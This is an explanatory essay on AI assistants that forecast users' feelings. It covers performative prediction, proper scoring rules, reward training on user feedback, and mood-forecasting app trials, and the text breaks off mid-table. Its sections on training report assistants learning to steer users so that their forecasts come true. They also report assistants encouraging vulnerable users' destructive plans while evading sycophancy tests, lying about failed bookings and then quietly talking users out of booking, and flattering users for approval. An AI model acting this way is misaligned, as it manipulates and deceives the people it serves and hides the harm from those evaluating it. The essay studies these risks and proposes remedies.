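*Mental AI* calls measures like loan repayment and body temperature external, because their meaning doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts the model's description of them. A hospital's death count is external in the same sense. Self-reported anxiety is reflexive, because a person has to interpret her own state to report it, and the system may have influenced that interpretation. Many measures, such as a clinician's rating, fall in between.

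A forecast of relief could affect any of the preprint's four layers: the woman's feelings, how she reports them, how she expresses them, and how other people treat her. A change in one layer can also change another. If her friends hear that she is relieved and stop calling, she might become lonelier while still insisting that she is relieved.

A change in self-report alone can make a forecast look more accurate. Suppose a user's distress is really 6 out of 10, the assistant predicted 4, and the forecast leads her to report 5. The measured error is one point, but the forecast was two points off. The preprint calls this post-deployment criterion endogeneity, meaning that using the system has changed the measure used to judge it. A person's standards can also shift, so that a week she would once have called a 6 now seems like a 5.

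A vague forecast can come true in more ways than a specific one. Mertens describes a patient with a hernia who takes a sugar pill, expecting it to make him better. The hernia might disappear, or it might remain but bother him less, in which case only his experience of it has improved. "You'll feel better" would be true in both cases, while "your hernia will be gone" would be true only in the first. Likewise, an assistant's forecast that "you'll be sleeping through the night by June" would be easier to check than a forecast of relief.

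*Mental AI* makes ten predictions and suggests a comparison to test each. The table covers eight of them.

| Question | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Do people adopt a system's label for their feelings? | Those who see the label, see no label, or see several possible labels |
| Does ambiguity make this more likely? | People with clear signals about their feelings and people with ambiguous ones |
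| Do memory and repeated contact strengthen the effect? | Users of a long-term system with memory and users who have one conversation |
| Does official authority strengthen it? | People who receive the same inference as a formal assessment or as optional advice |
| Does the ability to object protect people? | Users who can edit, delay or appeal a result and users who can't |
| Do narrow labels make people's language less varied? | People who see a few fixed labels and people who use their own words |
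| Does exposure inflate accuracy? | Outcomes measured after exposure and outcomes measured independently |
| Can tentative interpretations help? | People who receive tentative suggestions, one authoritative label, or no support |

The other two comparisons would test whether a system's different roles, such as companion and assessor, reinforce each other, and whether the effects are larger when there is little evidence besides a person's own word.

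The preprint contains no new data, so these remain proposals. The comparison of labels is closest to existing evidence because the skin-sensor experiment found that a system's interpretation changed which emotions people thought they had. The comparison of exposed and independent outcomes is the most direct test of accuracy. If a system's forecasts matched both kinds of outcome equally well, the preprint's central claim would be much weaker. But this comparison is hardest to make for relief, where it matters most, because nobody has a fully independent measure of it.

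### A trial that separates foresight from influence

The trial suggested earlier, which gave people randomly chosen hopeful or gloomy forecasts, could show whether forecasts influence how people feel, but not whether the assistant can predict it, because the assistant never made a real prediction. A better version would start with a real forecast for everyone. Suppose researchers recruit people who are about to give a presentation. A separate copy of the model predicts each person's average mood on the day of the presentation, from 0 to 100, so that the copy chatting with them can't hint at the forecast through its tone. The researchers store the number, then randomly assign people to four groups.

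| Group | What people see | What the group helps identify |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No forecast | Foresight, from how well stored forecasts match mood |
| Shown | The real forecast before the event | The effect of releasing forecasts, compared with the withheld group |
| Altered | The real forecast raised or lowered by 10 points | The influence of the number itself, from the difference between raised and lowered |
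| Late | The real forecast after the event, just before a final rating | Changes in memory or reporting, compared with the withheld group's final rating |

Suppose that in the withheld group, people whose stored forecast is 10 points higher have moods 2 points better. In the shown group, the same difference in forecasts goes with moods 3.5 points better. The assistant then has some foresight, but 1.5 of those 3.5 points come from showing people the forecast. The altered group provides a check if the effect is linear. The raised and lowered forecasts are 20 points apart, so the moods of people shown one or the other should differ by 3 points.

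Comparing the average mood of the shown and withheld groups tests only whether people feel better when they see forecasts. An average can hide opposite reactions, like those of the trusting and distrustful women in the previous section. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose giving groups different predictions and comparing the whole distribution of their outcomes, which could reveal such a split. They also find that a test with too few interventions can miss a real effect. If mood has a standard deviation of 20 points between people, researchers would need about 700 people with raised forecasts and 700 with lowered ones for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in average mood.

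As in the earlier design, random phone prompts would provide the main measure of mood, and everyone would rate the day as a whole at the end. The late group would see the forecast after the last prompt but before this final rating, so it couldn't have changed how the day felt. If their final ratings were still closer to the forecast than the withheld group's, the forecast would have changed how they remembered or described the day.

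The prompts still rely on self-report. To see whether a forecast has shifted people's standards, researchers could have them rate a written description of a stranger's day. If people who saw a hopeful forecast rate the stranger's day as better too, they are probably using the scale differently. The earlier design also included friends' ratings and records of what people did. Friends see only what someone expresses, and going out doesn't prove that someone enjoyed it. But a forecast that changed self-reports, friends' ratings and behavior would probably have changed more than the label people gave their feelings.

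For forecasts about relationships, researchers should randomly assign couples rather than individuals, since a forecast that one partner sees can affect the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar approach in hospitals, where researchers would randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

A company could also permanently withhold forecasts from a small group of people and use that group to check accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier approach: giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced and, where possible, separating out decisions made without access to those predictions. But without random assignment, people who never saw a forecast may differ from those who did. For example, someone who doesn't ask whether her relationship will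 last may have less reason to wonder than someone who does.

### How far could researchers alter a forecast?

Withholding a forecast is fairly easy to justify while nobody knows whether forecasts help. Altering one is harder to justify, because someone who asked a sincere question gets a number the researchers believe is wrong. OkCupid did this with match scores, where the likely harm was a dull date. Falsely predicting that someone will feel relieved after a breakup could lead them to end a good relationship. False hope could keep someone with a violent partner, so the trial wouldn't be safe even if every altered forecast were optimistic.

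Researchers should therefore limit altered forecasts to minor events, keep the changes small and exclude anyone in crisis. Participants should agree beforehand that some forecasts may be altered and learn afterwards whether theirs was. But knowing about possible alterations may make people trust every forecast less, so the trial could underestimate the influence of an ordinary assistant. Telling participants the truth afterwards also doesn't undo decisions they have already made. If the forecast is about a couple, the partner could be affected too and should also have to consent.

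Researchers could avoid most of the deception by using two models that are equally accurate in the withheld group but often disagree. If one predicts a mood of 55 for a person and the other predicts 65, researchers can randomly choose which one to show her. Both are honest forecasts, and any average difference in mood between people who see the higher and lower numbers comes from what they saw. This method measures influence only within the range where the models disagree. Using it for breakup forecasts would still be hard to defend, because the random choice could affect whether someone leaves her partner.

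## Would training teach an assistant to make its forecasts come true?

It could, if developers rewarded an assistant whenever its forecasts matched what users later reported. The assistant would get the same reward for causing an outcome as for foreseeing it, so it could learn to influence users without anyone intending it. In simulations, models have learned to do this when it raised their scores. The clearest evidence from real products is that rewarding assistants for users' approval has made them more flattering. None of the studies cited here shows a deployed assistant steering people's feelings to make its forecasts come true.

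### Three things a developer could reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score could depend on whether the assistant's past forecasts were accurate, whether users liked its replies, or whether they kept using it.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant by rewarding accurate forecasts. The assistant talks to women who have just left their partners, forecasts whether they will feel better in three months, and asks them then whether they do. In this invented example, half the women would feel better if they heard no forecast. Of those told they will feel better, 65% do, and of those told they won't, 30% do. The pessimistic forecast is right more often, 70% of the time, so training makes it more common. If the assistant comes to give it every time, only 30% of the women feel better,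 even though the developer rewarded only accuracy.

Users usually rate a reply long before anyone can check a three-month forecast, so training on approval mostly rewards forecasts that users like hearing. A woman who has half decided to leave will probably prefer "you'll feel relieved" to "it's hard to say". Training on approval may also reward influence, since a reply that talks her out of her doubts before she rates it may earn a better rating than one that leaves them in place.

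A reward for continued use could favour forecasts that give people a reason to come back. Suppose an assistant tells a user, "You may start having doubts in a week or two, so let's talk then." She now knows when to return and what to look out for. If she then notices doubts and writes again, the training update makes similar forecasts more likely. Approval and continued use also tend to go together, as they did in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

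### Why a good scoring rule isn't enough

A developer who wanted honest forecasts might look for a better way to score accuracy. Suppose a forecaster believes that a couple has a 30% chance of separating, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with a breakup again counted as 1. The average penalty is 0.42 for announcing 30% but only 0.30 for announcing 0%, so this scoring method rewards exaggeration.

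Squared error, the measure in the earlier examples, solves the problem. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The slope of the average penalty is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the honest forecast has the lowest average penalty. A scoring rule is proper if no other forecast beats the honest one on average, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Another strictly proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

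The argument treats *q* as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that stated this assumption outright: neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. If announcing *p* changes the chance to *R*(*p*), the slope of the expected penalty becomes

2(*p* − *R*(*p*)) + *R*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*),

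where *R*′(*p*) is how many points the chance moves for each point of the forecast. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero. The second isn't, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. The forecaster can therefore almost always lower the penalty by moving away from the honest answer. This is why, in the earlier example with two groups of couples, exaggerated forecasts of 70% and 30% scored slightly better than the correct 63% and 37%.

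Oesterheld and colleagues prove that squared error shares this problem with every other strictly proper rule. For any such rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. In their simulations of 948 cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

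When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule must penalise a mistake at some probabilities vastly more than the same mistake at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. The rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the score would depend on whether the couple heard 30% or 90%, even though either could be correct.

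No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, such as separating, staying together happily and staying together unhappily. Chan proposes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but Chan's model uses yes-or-no predictions and includes audits.

### How a hidden incentive can reappear

The second term in the slope disappears when a model learns from fixed records. If a developer has files on 10,000 couples from before the assistant existed, no forecast can change which of them separated, so training doesn't directly reward influence. Newer files are less safe because an earlier assistant's forecasts may have helped cause the outcomes in them. A model could then learn that women who hear "you'll feel relieved" usually do, and treat the forecast's effect as a fact about the women.

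Training a model on outcomes it helped cause gives it an incentive to influence them, but it won't necessarily act on that incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. They built a small test to see when learners start acting on a hidden incentive. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimises the immediate error. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's whole variance from the error on the next step.

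Ordinary training passed the test, because each update was based only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This often produced learners that made the false prediction. The measure of success was the same, but selection favoured learners that had made their own future easier to predict.

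Product development could also favor assistants that make their forecasts come true. Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant only on old records, releases both, and keeps the one whose forecasts come true more often. If one version happens to sound more certain, and this leads users to feel what it forecasts, the company will end up selecting it for its influence. Krueger and colleagues didn't study companies, but comparing the versions would serve the same function as the replacement step in their test.

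A system can also improve its accuracy by changing who uses it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. This change in audience may improve a recommendation system's measured performance. A breakup app could become more accurate in the same way if people in complicated relationships found its answers useless and left. The remaining users would be easier to predict, even if the app had never changed anyone's relationship.

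In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. The method worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

### Changing the person who does the judging

When users' satisfaction is the reward, a system can also raise its score by changing what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first conspiracy theory lowers the system's score by 100 points, because Bob still dislikes it. Each later one raises the score by 100, because he now wants them. A system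 that maximizes the total of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

It isn't obvious which Bob should do the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The table applies these objectives to the case of the woman who asked about leaving her boyfriend.

| What the assistant maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
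| Her satisfaction at each moment, as she rates it then | Making her easier to satisfy may pay off |
| Her satisfaction with everything, as she rates it at the end | Only her final opinion counts, so changing it may pay off even more |
| What she wanted at the start | The assistant may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| What she would have come to want without it | It gives up on helping her change for the better, and may still influence her |
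| Her satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her wishes develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her satisfaction with the next reply only | One reply can still manipulate her, and the assistant can't plan ahead |
| One set of wishes that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which wishes those are |
| Only what every possible version of her would prefer to inaction | Her possible selves may agree on nothing |

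An assistant that ignores how a user's wishes change can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man longs to be a poet but will hate being one. An assistant that serves only his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he gets.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It rules out influence that takes many steps and weakens the incentive for influence that works slowly, but it also hides later harm. A system that counts only the next click favors clickbait because it misses the users who later lose trust in it. Similarly, a breakup forecast might get a thumbs-up today and cause trouble in three months. Extending the period to three months would expose that harm, but it would also give the assistant three months in which to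 influence the user.

### Experiments with simulated users

The theory shows that an incentive exists but not whether a language model would learn to act on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now long out of date. They trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

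One of their four settings comes close to a conditional forecast. A user asks the chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Simulated users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies. During training, the chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. It had learned to influence users' choices because their later feelings affected its score. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic because it guarantees a good experience.

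In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive. Only some of them, who were given traits such as gullibility or overdependence, rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect it.

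The attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but could backfire. In a third setting, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

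The researchers found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their experiments did not involve real users, and they chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so in products.

### What happened in real products

Meta has since trained chatbots on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving this reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Only about 0.1%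 of messages normally get a heart, so the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers trained it too heavily on the reward, it also began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. The version with the 28% gain scored lower on both helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, although the paper's introduction describes the gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety".

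Another Meta project aimed at engagement itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. The team also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

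The team concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards, but kept using them to choose training examples. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model could learn to flatter users instead of answering better. In the twelfth version, a reward model scored the new replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. A week of engagement data also can't show whether users were better off three months later.

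The best-known failure was an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, any of which could affect someone deciding whether to end a relationship. Some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

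In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should discourage replies that people enjoy and later regret. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, it could also reward slower kinds of influence.

Users may reward influence from other assistants too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users in ways they would regret, and found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored a more disempowering reply above a less disempowering one.

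All this evidence is about approval and engagement. OpenAI says its rewards take into account, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, but it doesn't mention checking later whether users felt as the assistant predicted. Without such a check, an assistant has little direct incentive to make its emotional forecasts come true. The more immediate risk is that it learns to make forecasts people want to hear, some of which may then come true because people believed them. The incentive would become more direct if companies used assistants' long-term memory to follow up on forecasts and reward the correct ones.

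### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding a system for outcomes it could have influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the system. When people do see the answer, the reward is always zero. With *I* equal to 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* a proper score, the reward is

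*I* × *S*.

Since an answer nobody reads can't influence anyone, the system does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

In a test with 26 fictional companies, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The system learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if its forecasts weren't published. But if it correctly predicted a profit of 6 and the forecast was published, the profit rose to 7.8. The only forecast that would have been right after publication was 10.5. More training couldn't fix the error, because the system learned only from profits that its forecasts hadn't affected.

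With the same design, the breakup app in the mathematical example would have kept its first forecast, a distress of 4, instead of drifting down to 2. The women who heard 4 would still have ended up at 3, so a counterfactual oracle's forecasts influence people even though it has no incentive to influence them.

An assistant trained only on the answers it hid from users would also learn slowly. If it hid one answer in a hundred, the other 99 users would contribute nothing to its training, and the hundredth wouldn't get an answer she may have badly wanted. She would probably ask another chatbot. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first system might then predict what happens after she reads the second one's answer. Their design also needs an automatic check that nobody can manipulate, but checking a forecast of relief depends on the user's own report.

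*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design that gives every user a real answer. The answer is hidden only inside the system's planning model, so the system forecasts as if its statement had no effect. This is especially useful for warnings, which people want to prevent from coming true. However, the forecasts depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them, and data from users who did read them can't directly test that.

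Retraining would also avoid rewarding influence directly, but the starting point can then determine which self-consistent forecast people hear, as in the earlier example of the couple.

Limiting what a system can say helps less with forecasts about relationships. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no", so that it can't compose a manipulative message. They warn that this works badly when giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. "Will we last?" may be such a question, since even a plain "no" could make a couple give up.

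### Penalizing changes in the user

A developer could instead let the system learn from live outcomes and penalize it for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They rewarded their system for engagement, and also for recommendations that would have suited the users' original preferences and the preferences the users would have developed with random recommendations. The table compares this system with one that maximized only engagement.

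| Recommendations judged by | Engagement only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher total is unsurprising, since the second system was trained to maximize it. The more useful result is that engagement fell by 30%, a loss that a company might not want to accept. The results were similar when the researchers trained the system on a learned model of the users, as a real company might have to. But the simulated users were much simpler than people.

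The hardest part of applying the penalty to an assistant would be choosing the baseline. Random recommendations can stand in for having no recommender, but random replies to a woman asking about her boyfriend wouldn't show how she would have felt without the assistant. A developer would need a comparison group that received no forecast. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also discourages harmless changes. If an assistant correctly told a nervous user that her presentation would probably go better than she feared, and this calmed her, the penalty would still apply.

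## Can a forecast help by changing what it predicts?

A penalty on influence would also discourage forecasts that help people by turning out wrong, such as a forecast of a miserable Sunday that leads someone to invite friends over. The mood app EmotiCal was designed to produce this effect, and people who saw its forecasts reported better moods than people who only logged their moods. But the trial was small, and the forecasts came with suggestions of things to do, which may explain the whole improvement. Later trials with psychiatric patients have mostly found no benefit, with one recent exception.

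### How EmotiCal made its forecasts

Hollis, Konrad and colleagues (2017), in *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?*, tested the app for three weeks. In the first two weeks, users rated their mood at least twice a day from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). They also picked activities that had affected their mood, such as sleep, exercise or seeing a particular friend, and rated each one's effect from −2 to 2.

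In the third week, some users also saw a graph of their mood over the past two days, with forecasts for the current day and the next two. They could add up to two activities to each coming day from a list of ten. After a user chose an activity and wrote down when she would do it and how she expected it to help, the forecast for the day of the activity rose.

The baseline forecast and the rise came from different models. The baseline came from an ARIMA model, a standard method that predicts the next values in a series from recent values and recent errors. It used only past moods, and its forecasts missed by an average of 1.13 points on the seven-point scale. Hollis and colleagues chose it because the other model would have predicted the same mood every day, and a moving line gave users "a more dynamic experience". They don't compare its error with that of a flat line. In *EmotiCal*, a short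 account of building the models, Springer also justifies the choice on the grounds that mood follows daily and weekly cycles, which such models can include. But two weeks include each weekday only twice, so the app had little chance to learn a weekly cycle.

The second model was a separate linear regression for each user:

mood = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₄*x*₁₄

Each *x* is the user's rating of one of 14 types of activity, and each *b* is the weight that best fitted her records. To predict how much a bike ride would add tomorrow, the app multiplied the weight for cycling by her average past rating of it.

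This model explained 50% of the variation in mood, with an average error of 0.64 points, but it was explaining current moods and not forecasting later ones. It also relied on users' own explanations. Someone who felt good and credited the bike ride had already told the app that cycling improved her mood. Some of the fit may also have been chance. With *k* unrelated predictors and *n* entries, a regression explains on average

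*k* / (*n* − 1)

of the variation in pure noise, which is 52% for 14 predictors and 28 entries. Most users probably picked fewer than 14 types of activity, and the models were statistically significant on average, so they weren't fitting noise alone. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, in *Mood Modeling*, later explained 61% of the variation using 2,875 entries from 70 users. The larger sample reduces the problem of chance, but these models used people's explanations of their moods too.

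The app didn't always display the boost that the regression predicted. Predicted boosts ranged from 0.10 to 2.7 points. The designers adjusted unusually small ones, which they worried would make activities seem hardly worth doing, and very large ones, which users might not have believed. Enlarging a boost to encourage someone is steering, whether or not it is ethical to do so for her benefit.

### What happened when people saw the forecasts

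The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to either see the forecasts or carry on logging. The table shows their average mood.

| Group | First two weeks | Third week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and suggestions | 0.55 | 1.04 | +0.50 |
| Logging only | 0.84 | 0.79 | −0.06 |

The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (*p* = .028). But in the third week, the group with forecasts was only 0.25 points ahead. The rest of the 0.56-point difference comes from its lower starting point, which was probably due to chance. Unusually low averages tend to rise anyway, so a fairer estimate of the effect would be between 0.25 and 0.56 points.

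A standard questionnaire about positive and negative emotions showed no difference. Hollis and colleagues suggest that it may have missed such a recent change, since people had seen forecasts for only a week. However, the questionnaire asked about that same week.

Some users may instead have matched their daily ratings to the forecast without any change in mood. They entered the ratings in the same app that displayed the forecasts, and on the same scale. One user said that seeing the graph "made me try to be as positive as possible", which could mean that she felt better or that she gave herself higher ratings.

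The trial was also poorly suited to detecting harm. Hollis and colleagues excluded 32 people, almost as many as they kept, for logging too little or making no entries in the final week. (The paper's figures for recruitment and exclusion don't add up.) The forecasts appeared only in that week, so the results would have left out anyone who saw a gloomy forecast and immediately stopped using the app.

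### Was it the forecasts or the suggestions?

Several results point to the suggestions. Users rated how actively they examined the forecasts at only 2.09 out of 7. Half of the suggestions came from the regression, and the researchers picked the other half by hand, based on a questionnaire about each user's psychological needs. People who planned more of the hand-picked activities reported more success in improving their mood, but planning more of the regression's suggestions made no clear difference.

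Planning activities can also help without a forecast. Hollis and colleagues cite a review of 17 trials with 1,109 people, in which scheduling enjoyable activities reduced symptoms of depression. They recommend comparing a version of the app that only forecasts with one that only plans. Adding a group that gets both would show whether a forecast makes people more likely to follow a suggestion.

People who saw forecasts didn't report doing significantly more to improve their mood than people who didn't see them, but they rated what they did as more successful. This is some evidence against the idea that low forecasts prompted them to act. They may have chosen better activities, or the app may have led them to expect more from the same activities.

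### Why a low forecast needs a remedy

EmotiCal in effect made two forecasts, one outright and one conditional. Suppose the graph showed a mood of −1 for tomorrow, rising to 0 if the user met a friend. If the graph led her to meet the friend and she felt better, the outright forecast of −1 made itself false, while the conditional forecast came true.

Whether she benefits depends on how likely she is to act. If *q* is the chance that the forecast gets her to do the activity, *g* is how much the activity improves her mood, and *d* is how much hearing the low forecast lowers it, the average change is

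*qg* − *d*.

Suppose meeting the friend gives her one point and seeing the forecast takes away 0.3. If the forecast gets her to go half the time, she gains 0.2 points on average. If it gets her to go less than 30% of the time, she would have been better off not seeing it. Failure to follow through is a problem, since half of the EmotiCal users who answered the survey said they had completed fewer than half of their plans.

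When there is no remedy, *q* is zero and the forecast only does harm. This could happen if the forecast arrives too late to change anything, or if the cause is a bereavement or a wait for medical results. A false alarm does the same harm, and EmotiCal must have produced some false alarms, since its average error was more than a point.

A low forecast doesn't always do harm, though. A forecast of −1 may comfort someone who expected −2. People with depression often expect the worst, so an accurate forecast could be better news for them than for anyone else. A low forecast would do the most harm to someone who expected an ordinary day and couldn't do anything to improve it.

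### Warnings for people with mood disorders

*Effectiveness of a Smartphone App With a Wearable Activity Tracker* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an app given to patients in South Korea with depression or bipolar disorder. The app forecast their mood for the next three days and showed the forecast with facial icons. It also scored their sleep, activity, light exposure and heart rhythm, gave advice, and sent a warning when the scores fell too low.

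Over a year, ten patients with the app had 66% fewer episodes of depression or mania than 33 patients without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the figure rose to 97%. Such a large change in a study of only 43 patients is a reason to distrust both numbers. The researchers also hadn't assigned patients at random, and they excluded anyone who wore the tracker less than 60% of the time. The results offer some support for the first step of the mechanism. After a warning, patients tended to walk more and get more light during the day than patients whose scores would have triggered a warning but who didn't receive one.

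A stronger trial, randomized and double-blind, followed in June 2026. Ji Won Yeom and colleagues compared the group's app with a sham version and found fewer recurrences among people using the real app, according to Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing Circadian Rhythms Reduces Recurrence of Mood Episodes*. The Mental Elf says the app was meant to prevent episodes by stabilizing the body clock. The benefit could therefore come from regular sleep, with the forecasts adding little or nothing.

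Five months later, Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert (2026) wrote in *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* that all randomized trials using phone and wearable data to predict and prevent bipolar episodes had failed. They don't cite the Korean trial. They try to explain why observational studies still report more than 95% accuracy in predicting episodes. One reason they give is that some studies extract 6,552 features from recordings of a patient's voice, and at the usual 5% significance threshold about 330 of these would seem to predict episodes by chance. Another is that researchers often fit their models to data from the whole study, including data from after the day they are predicting, which a working app wouldn't have.

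The trials may also have been too short. In two of the best known, which lasted six and nine months, each patient had less than a 20% chance of a new episode. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 patients per group, and neither trial had that many in total. Trials this short and small can't rule out a useful effect on relapse.

Trials of monitoring mood without forecasting it have also mostly found no clear effect. Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, combined eight randomized trials with 1,230 participants. They found no clear effect on symptoms of bipolar disorder and a small, borderline improvement in depression after a year. In three of the trials, a nurse also contacted patients whose data suggested they were getting worse. *The effect of smartphone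 based monitoring and treatment*, a more recent Danish trial of 201 people with bipolar disorder, found no difference in its main outcome, mood instability. But Hollis and colleagues mention an earlier Danish trial in which patients who monitored themselves tended to have more depressive symptoms than the control group.

### Who could be harmed?

Depression makes it harder to start activities, so a forecast of low mood with a suggestion may do less for the people who most need it. If someone can't get out of bed, "you'll feel better if you go for a run" gives them one more thing to fail at. In a US trial that fits this concern, a self-management app for bipolar disorder didn't significantly reduce relapses overall but did among low-risk patients, according to Physician's Weekly. The trial is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because the app tracked symptoms and gave feedback, with support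 from a coach. The benefit in one subgroup could also be due to chance.

Direct evidence of harm is scarce because few trials look for it. *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues, 2026) brought together 111 studies of mood monitoring in depression and bipolar disorder. About 2% of participants reported worse mood, 4% reported burden or stress, and 5% self-harmed. Self-harm is common in both conditions, and the percentages have no comparison group, so they don't show that monitoring caused the self-harm. But some people with depression described monitoring as confronting and stressful, and wanted it to focus more on positives.

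A second experiment by Hollis and colleagues suggests that the effect of dwelling on negative events depends on how negative they are. For a month, 105 people used a diary app to record either only positive or only negative events. Those whose entries were, on average, very negative became less happy, while those who recorded mildly negative events became happier. Participants chose which events to record, so the very negative events themselves may have made people less happy.

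During the EmotiCal trial, researchers phoned participants every week and checked their entries for signs of self-harm. People who use a consumer app may have nobody checking on them. Moobly, a free iPhone app, is already advertised as a way to "predict what's ahead with AI".

### Would less fear of a breakup help people leave?

An assistant could correct people's exaggerated fear of a breakup, which would matter most to those who stay only because they fear how leaving will feel. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether the correction would help these people make better decisions.

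Suppose two women are each deciding whether to leave, and each will leave if the benefit seems greater than the distress. The numbers are invented.

| | Real benefit of leaving | Benefit as she sees it | Real distress | Distress as she fears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
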